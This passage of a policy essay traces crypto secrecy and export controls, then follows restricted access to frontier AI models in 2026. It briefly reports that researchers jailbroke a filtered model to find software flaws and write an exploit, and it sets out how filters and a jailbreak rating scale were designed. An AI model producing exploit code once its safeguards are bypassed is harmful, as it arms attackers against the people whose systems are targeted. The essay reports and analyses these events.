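where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The recipient then finds a number d such that d × N leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). Raising C to the power d, mod N, gives back M.

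With the tiny primes 5 and 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient works out that d is 11 and recovers the message by computing 18^11 mod 35, which is 2. An eavesdropper sees 35 and 18 but needs the two primes to find d. Factoring 35 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor N on ordinary computers when the primes have hundreds of digits.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, added a way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging messages in public. They start from two known numbers, x and q. One picks a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other picks a secret number b and sends x^b mod q. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, mod q, so both get the same key, x^(ab) mod q.

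American researchers who knew nothing of this work soon published the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with a practical method, RSA, of which Cocks's scheme is a special case. The dates come from Ellis's references:

| Idea | GCHQ paper | Public paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
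| Method using the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key by exchanging powers | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

Williamson had the last idea well before he wrote it up, so its gap should be somewhat longer. GCHQ began publishing the papers only in December 1997, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

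Secrecy therefore delayed the public by a few years at most, and perhaps by less in practice, because few people outside governments had networked computers to protect in 1970. It may also have limited what GCHQ gained from its own discovery. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that the British saw neither its use for managing keys nor the possibility of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message and whether someone has altered it. He seems to be wrong about keys, given how Ellis says his search began, but Ellis's history contains nothing about signatures, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976.

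### Attempts to keep control in the United States

The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, could not classify work that academics had done without its help. In July 1977 one of its employees warned the main American society of electrical engineers that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference might break the arms export laws. The researchers took legal advice and presented the papers anyway. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended, as a compromise, that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, and the NSA rarely asked for changes, but researchers in other countries had no reason to take part.

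Export rules had more effect because companies had to obey them. American law classed encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were limited to about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

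In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to allow strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. The NSA had designed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to police who had legal authority to listen. The cipher was secret. Five outside experts examined it with the government's permission and found no serious weakness, but this did little to persuade anyone else. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that users could forge the data that identified a chip to the police, and so encrypt calls that the government could not decrypt. Hardly anyone outside the government bought Clipper phones.

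The export rules also treated code printed in a book differently from the same code on a disk. The State Department allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export a textbook by Schneier, but not a floppy disk containing code from the book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt the encryption program PGP by scanning thousands of pages of its printed code. Daniel Bernstein, who as a student had wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that his source code was protected speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never decided whether source code is protected speech.

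### Relaxation and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, but let companies export 56-bit products only if they promised to add a way to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. A survey the following year counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, so American companies were losing sales under rules that didn't keep encryption from foreigners. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

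American officials had also asked other governments to adopt key recovery, which was probably the closest anyone came to proposing international control of encryption. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse it in 1997. Britain was more sympathetic. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ pressed ministers before the 1997 election to outlaw public-key encryption unless the agency held everyone's private keys.

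Internationally, the Wassenaar Arrangement survived. Thirty-three countries set it up in 1996 to coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on a control list, but each decides for itself which exports to license, and there are no inspections. In 1998 they lifted controls on most encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits but, at the urging of the United States, set a 64-bit limit on keys in mass-market software. They dropped that limit two years later. Specialised products with stronger encryption stayed on the list, and software in the public domain remained exempt.

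The list may have slowed sales of specialised equipment to some governments, but it did not limit what states could develop or use. A country with plans for a centrifuge still needed rotors and bearings, which exporters could refuse to sell, whereas anyone with a description of the RSA algorithm needed only a computer. Earlier openness probably would not have made international control much easier, because governments had so little to control.

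Relaxing the controls made strong encryption available to criminals and hostile governments, but it also let people shop, bank and talk privately online without trusting every network that carried their data. The ideas in Diffie and Hellman's paper underlie most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

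### Crypto AG

While the NSA was trying to restrict strong encryption, it also helped sell weak encryption to foreign governments. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, supplied cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, draws on a classified CIA history of the company. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. From 1967 the NSA designed the inner workings of the company's electronic models, and in 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million.

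The machines mixed each message with a stream of characters that looked random. In the rigged versions, the stream repeated itself at fairly short intervals, so NSA analysts with powerful computers could find the pattern, sometimes in seconds. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from these machines. The targets included NATO members such as Italy, Spain and Turkey.

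The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had ties to the West and never bought from it, so the operation worked best against governments that trusted Switzerland or the West. It lasted until 2018 and was a triumph by the CIA's own standards, so the agency may well have thought it worthwhile even if it was eventually exposed.

*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees intelligence, accepts the CIA history as authentic, although some of the history's details about Switzerland are wrong. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company, and later used the company's weak machines with American consent. Even so, the delegation concluded that it was irresponsible for the Swiss government to buy encryption from foreign suppliers. The delegation could not be sure that all the important files had survived,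 because the intelligence service had broken the rules by destroying some of its correspondence with foreign partners as late as 2011–2014.

### The suspect random-number standard

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software needs a good source of random numbers. The NSA designed one, called Dual_EC, and promoted it as a public standard. Ashur and Luykx report in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in November 2005, before the American standards institute did.

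Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that mathematicians can add together and multiply by whole numbers. At each step the generator computes a secret number r. It outputs most of the digits of rQ and uses rP to set its next internal state. If somebody had chosen the points so that P = eQ, for an e that only they knew, then

rP = e(rQ)

In 2007, two Microsoft researchers pointed out a possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knew e, the secret number relating the two points, could take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for its missing bits, multiply the resulting points by e, and predict everything the generator produced afterwards. The NSA had supplied the points without showing how it chose them, and nobody outside the agency can prove that it kept e.

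The suspicion grew much stronger in 2013, when former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's efforts to weaken commercial encryption. Reuters then reported that the government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include Dual_EC in its software (Menn, 2017, *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*). ISO and other bodies withdrew their support. Someone else can also take over a backdoor. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that intruders had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC with a point of their own.

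### Simon and Speck

The NSA had meanwhile published Simon and Speck in 2013, two ciphers for small devices with little computing power, such as sensors and identification tags. The United States proposed them to ISO the following year.

Some objections were technical. Delegates complained that the designers had not explained their choices, that existing ciphers already met the need, and that academics had partly succeeded in attacking the new ones. Other objections were about the NSA. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Menn, citing Snowden's documents. Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, asked how people could rely on ISO standards from a source that had compromised earlier ones. Not all the allies agreed. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, though he said that trust in American government participants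 no longer existed.

The NSA replied that it firmly believed both ciphers were secure and that it wanted them to protect American government equipment. NSA's *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs* cited more than 50 outside papers and theses that had found no weakness, and recommended the older AES cipher wherever a device could run it. But Curtis Dukes, who led the agency's defensive division until the division was disbanded, told Menn there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the new ciphers.

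In early 2017, 15 countries voted for the proposal and 8 against, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed, while 26 abstained. The Americans then withdrew the versions most open to attack and published an explanation of the design. Both ciphers, Simon and Speck, repeat a simple scrambling step many times, and a careful designer leaves a safety margin by adding more repetitions than any known attack can defeat. *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017) put this margin above 25% in every version. Critics used the paper's own figures to calculate a margin of less than 19% for every version of Speck. The designers called this a misunderstanding, and would not say whether the NSA knew of unpublished attacks.

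The proposal won the next ballot by 15 votes to 7, but in the following one only 14 countries supported it, with 8 against. In April 2018 the delegations meeting in Wuhan voted 8 to 4 to cancel the project, with 4 abstaining. Neal Ziring of the NSA told Computer Business Review that both were "good block ciphers with solid security". Tomer Ashur, a Belgian delegate who had campaigned against them, accused the agency of bullying and half-truths, and said that the Russians and Chinese were more cooperative about explaining their designs. His comparison seems too favorable to Russia, because a year later another cryptographer found an undisclosed structure in a component, used in two Russian algorithms, that the designers had presented as random.

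The refusal was also incomplete. In November 2018, a different ISO committee published standards for using both ciphers in radio identification tags, as NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* pointed out. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in 2024.

### Secrecy or deception?

Deception probably did more damage than secrecy. When GCHQ admitted in 1997 that it had hidden public-key encryption for more than twenty years, the news embarrassed hardly anyone, because GCHQ had not sold anybody a deliberately weakened version. By contrast, Crypto AG's customers and the programmers who used Dual_EC had relied on products they had reason to think were sound.

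Secrecy, though, made it harder for the NSA to regain trust after the deception. Anyone could study Simon and Speck, and Schneier doubted that they had back doors. But years of failed attacks by academics could not rule out a better attack known only to the NSA.

The NSA's secrecy had made even its honest help look suspicious. In the 1970s critics suspected that it had weakened the Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher designed at IBM. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the cipher resisted it unusually well. IBM later revealed that its designers had known about the method in 1974, strengthened the cipher against it, and kept quiet after talking to the NSA. The critics were right, however, that the cipher's 56-bit key was too short.

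American standards could still win foreign trust if foreigners took part in making them. AES came from a public competition that two Belgians won in 2000. In 2023 the American standards institute finished another competition, for the kind of small devices that Simon and Speck were meant to protect. It chose a cipher developed largely in Austria.

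## Restricted access to frontier AI in 2026

Governments could not keep encryption from anyone who had read how it worked. Companies have much more control over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Customers of a closed model send text to the company's computers and get text back, but they never receive the model weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. The company can therefore choose its users and cut them off suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic cut off every user of its two newest models after the US government ordered it to exclude foreigners.

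### Reasons for keeping a model closed

A company that keeps its weights and methods secret only to stop rivals from copying them has no reason to turn away paying customers. Most of China's leading developers instead publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, they gave up revenue in exchange for trust and worldwide use.

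A company may restrict who can use a model because it fears misuse. A model that finds security flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who use them to break in. A company worried about this needs to know who its users are and what they are doing. It can loosen the restrictions once software makers have patched the flaws or its own safeguards are good enough.

A government may also want its own agencies and companies to have a capability that rivals lack. Restrictions with this aim tend to depend on nationality and have no obvious end point.

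The motives for restricting access are mixed. When Anthropic restricted its strongest model in April, it gave the danger of cyberattacks as the reason, but in the same announcement it argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Who is left out and what would end the restriction are usually more informative than the motives.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that the model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in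 a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. Attackers cannot work out the details from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can check that they match it, which proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw when it published the hash.

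In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. Some people dismissed the restriction as publicity.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identified checking, reporting and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck. Keeping the model closed only helps if this work gets done before other developers catch up. Anthropic expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards.

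On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. A small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public received Fable 5, which had filters meant to block dangerous requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months before this public release the company had believed that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

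### The executive order of 2 June

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order on government access to such models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

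Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had postponed a signing planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and it cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

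*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects mainly to the classified threshold. Nobody outside the American system can see which models the order covers or why. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but it does so under a published law. The secrecy has some justification, because a published threshold would show developers how to stay just below it, and publishing the tests might reveal what the NSA knows about attacking computers. But allies that cannot see the threshold cannot tell whether the American government is holding a model back because it is dangerous or because it is useful.

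### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order and three days after Fable's release, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received a letter at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

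Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the directive could apply inside Anthropic's offices. Like the McMahon Act of 1946, the directive made no exception for allies.

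The cause was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that other companies had also given warnings. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* reported that officials were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

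The government disclosed little of its reasoning, but it had a reasonable case. Fable was the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards, so anyone who completely defeated those safeguards would have had a tool that Anthropic was otherwise giving only to vetted partners. Anthropic thought someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The warning came from a large technology company that was also a Glasswing partner. Leaving access open risked irreversible harm, such as an attack on a power grid, whereas officials could restore access later if the warning proved exaggerated.

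Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had unlocked nothing special. It had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would expose only harmless behaviour, and it considered Amazon's finding a breach of this kind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Every model the company tested could reproduce the single exploit, even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

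Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is fairly specific, and Amazon and the government could check it. If it is right, the directive denied foreigners something they could easily get elsewhere. That would not make the first reaction unreasonable, since much of the joint review came in the two weeks that followed.

The form of the directive is harder to defend. An American criminal could have used Amazon's method just as well as a foreign one, and the directive also excluded allied security teams and Anthropic's own engineers. A nationality rule makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, though these can work through American accounts. Officials may have used export law, which mostly concerns foreigners, because it was the power they had after the executive order had just ruled out licensing.

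### How the controls ended

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all American. His department had assessed "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

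Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. The company reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. It also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government evaluators and provide computing power for their research.

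According to DW, Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not. The executive order had made cooperation voluntary, but after June a company had reason to wonder what would happen if it declined. Lutnick's explanation in Fortune (2026) was that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which sounds broader than fixing a jailbreak.

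Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the policy reversals were themselves bad for security. Restricting a model just before release does not slow development of the next one, and shutting out allied testing institutes leaves everyone with less evidence in a shared crisis. RUSI adds that focusing on the newest closed models draws attention away from weaker ones. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a model that was already on sale to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

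Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that required a transparent process and technical evidence. It also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. If the scale had existed in June, the company and the government could at least have based their arguments on the same criteria.

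### Staged releases by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model for disinformation. In late June 2026 it at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, this time reportedly at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes a request to limit the release to vetted partners. OpenAI later staged access to the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and Google at first restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon.

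RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for staged access, such as vetting experts before giving them a version without safeguards. It objects that each company sets its own tiers and that anyone denied access has no recourse. It also sees a risk that the government will capture the companies. Giving the government early access can help a company win contracts, and a company negotiating alone is poorly placed to refuse. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two were still in court over it in July.

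### Who had access outside the United States

The following table shows how access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models changed.

| From | Mythos, with fewer safeguards | Fable, with strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Not yet released |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements (Mythos Preview) | Not yet released |
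| 9 June | A small number of partners (Mythos 5) | The public |
| 12 June | No customers (Mythos 5) | No customers |
| 26 June | Selected American organisations | No customers |
| 1 July | Selected American organisations, with talks on adding foreign ones | The public worldwide |
| 1 September | Vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Mythos 5.1) | The public (Fable 5.1) |
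| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | The public |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had access to Fable before its launch. According to Anthropic, the institute, the US government and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. The institute's arrangement with the company gave Britain no protection against an order from Washington, because British officials were still foreign nationals.

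The European Union did worse. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the directive took that access away within days. RUSI finds that companies are reluctant to cooperate with the AI Office, despite its legal powers, because it is a regulator. The British institute has no such powers, which may be why companies are more willing to give it access. A legal right to evaluate a model is also little help to a hospital or bank that wants to use the model to find flaws in its own systems.

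### How allies responded

Allied governments and companies had lost a tool for defending their networks, and Axios reported that this had weakened their cyber capabilities. The June G7 summit in Évian included attempts to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump and the companies there but did not discuss the directive, and that the meeting was inconclusive. Such a scheme might satisfy G7 members, but Chatham House expects it to deepen other countries' fear of falling behind.

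Plans for domestic models are harder to attribute to the directive. At about this time, a group of British companies that included BAE Systems and Babcock announced that they would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission had just published a technological sovereignty package that included a proposed law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. The cut-off probably strengthened the push for such projects, as RUSI thinks, but a draft European law takes much longer than a few weeks to prepare, and the British group presumably also took time to assemble. Latin American governments had launched their own model, Latam-GPT, in February, before Mythos existed.

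The directive did make the argument for these projects much stronger, because supporters could now cite a case of Washington cutting off an ally. Until June they could only warn that it might happen. Few of the projects are likely to produce a model near the frontier, and RUSI is sceptical that countries can achieve full independence. Some governments may instead build on open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national programme, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen.

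### China's draft export restrictions

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed restrictions of their own. Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies to a list of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. It covers 23 AI technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements among them.

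The bans would apply to AI systems that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and to models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". Developers would need licences to export the weights, source code or architecture of a frontier model. A model would count as one if it met any of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the computing work done;
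- it has at least two trillion parameters, as the individual weights are called;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some recognised measure, such as overall performance, safety or volume of use.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that threshold. Only four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third could apply to many more, because rankings disagree and a model would need to place high on only one of them.

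Chinese companies could still release open-weight models under the draft. It exempts anything already public, which, as ChinaTalk points out, gives companies a reason to publish quickly. The commerce ministry has also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, and it says most AI technology will remain free to export. But the government could later stop issuing licences automatically, and countries that chose Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington would then face a similar dependence on Beijing.

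There is no good evidence that the June directive caused the proposal. China has added technologies to the list regularly since 2001. One of the new provisions covers sales of domestic technology to foreign owners, and ChinaTalk traces it to Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing had the deal reversed. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who say the draft reflects how China has gone from importing technology to exporting it and now has core technologies to protect. Their reasoning is much like that of American officials. The computing threshold also matches the one in an American rule of January 2025, and the Chinese ministry referred to international practice in explaining its draft.

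Consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the restrictions as a proposal. However, one part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, and the requirement also covers transfers already under way. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the range of activities they must register remains unsettled.

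### The American rule on remote computing

The United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

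The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers might use 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 750 chips would take about two years to match the largest Chinese training run so far, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts in several places, but training a large model works best on closely connected chips, and the rule counts linked data centres together.

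Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are mostly exempt. None of the five countries is an American adversary, and the exemption gives their governments another reason to think the United States is protecting its own companies as well as its security.

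The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of model weights. The United States dropped a general control on weights a month after China proposed one.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had advised that providing computing power was not an export. BIS had also asked Congress for a law letting it regulate remote access, which suggests it doubted its existing authority. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual phrase that WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

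Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February, 90 days from the rule's start, to get licences. Like the Chinese draft, the rule arose from older disputes, since Washington was trying to enforce its chip controls before Mythos was publicly known.

### How long exclusive access lasts

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Prices also fell. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent by the user and $125 per million returned by the model, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for a later public model. But the public version had filters, and Anthropic was still restricting Mythos in October, six months after Glasswing began.

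Those filters will matter less once another developer releases a similar model without them. Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months implies that this could happen between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after Glasswing began. That forecast may be too short, since the company was arguing that defenders should hurry. But less than three months after Glasswing began, the government was worried enough about GPT-5.6 to seek a limited release, so at least one American rival may not have been far behind.

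Open-weight models are the most important comparison for excluded countries, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. RUSI finds that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed sharply and that some open models come close on cyber benchmarks, though closed models still lead at the hardest kinds of exploitation. It also cautions that the evidence for the common claim that open models lag by only months is disputed. Kimi's success on Amazon's examples doesn't show how large the gap is, since Haiku could reproduce the exploit too.

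If exclusivity lasts 8 to 14 months, a 30-day government preview would take up about 7 to 12% of it. The 90-day preview in the earlier draft of the executive order would have taken up about 21 to 37%, which helps explain why the preview's length was so contentious.

A company can also renew its lead with newer models. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by September. Partners with access to each new version could stay ahead even if outsiders matched every version within a year. The American atomic monopoly ended permanently when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but countries without access to the newest AI models could match one version after another and still be behind.

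## Would a closed national AI programme block a later agreement?

In 2026 private companies built the strongest AI models, and governments intervened mostly over who could use them. Some American writers want their government to go much further and run a closed programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The programme would keep its model weights, methods and internal uses from outsiders. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar effort, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of such a programme often favour international agreement too, and expect an American lead to produce a better one.

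### The case for a secure lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a closed national AI programme in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its first owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He thought China could compete, so he argued that the United States had to build it first and stop its secrets from leaking. His chapter *Lock down the labs* describes Szilard's campaign for secrecy about fission, which Bohr opposed because he insisted that secrecy must never enter physics, and sides with Szilard. Aschenbrenner thought American companies guarded their research so badly that China would in effect get its leading research from labs in San Francisco and London.

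He wanted the lead mainly for the time it would give. A developer whose newest system behaved dangerously could stop and fix it if it had a lead of one or two years, but would be tempted to press on if the lead were only one or two months. If that is right, even the excluded countries would be safer with one clear leader than with two closely matched rivals.

Aschenbrenner also thought the lead would help the United States bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted limits. He took the Quebec Agreement as a model for the coalition of democracies that would build the technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for the limits.

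A separate argument for secrecy concerns terrorists and criminals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Because threats that may restrain a government would not restrain a terrorist group, states have to deny such groups the means to attack. The paper proposes licensing and tracking every advanced chip, much as governments track enriched uranium, and shutting down any moved to the wrong country. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that governments cannot wait until the danger is obvious to work on security, because secure data centres and chips take years to design and build.

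Hendrycks and his co-authors reject an American monopoly. They want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider security against a superpower implausible. They say it would take years and American companies would lose much of their staff, because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of them. Their argument therefore supports keeping the weights of dangerous models off the internet much more than it supports hiding a whole programme from Beijing.

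O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a more detailed bargain than Aschenbrenner's. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and deny the means to build it to states that refused to join. The United States and its allies could enforce this because they contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Poorer members could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them, computing capacity and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk losing its supply of advanced chips and software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* contains a similar plan, under which only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips.

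O'Keefe's version is more practical because the leader would not have to hand everything over at once. It could supply computing power year by year and stop if the other side cheated. But he worries that a badly designed scheme would let a member take chips or weights and then leave. He also leaves open whether China could join.

### Why a rival might not wait

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear forces, China and Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before it finished, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited.

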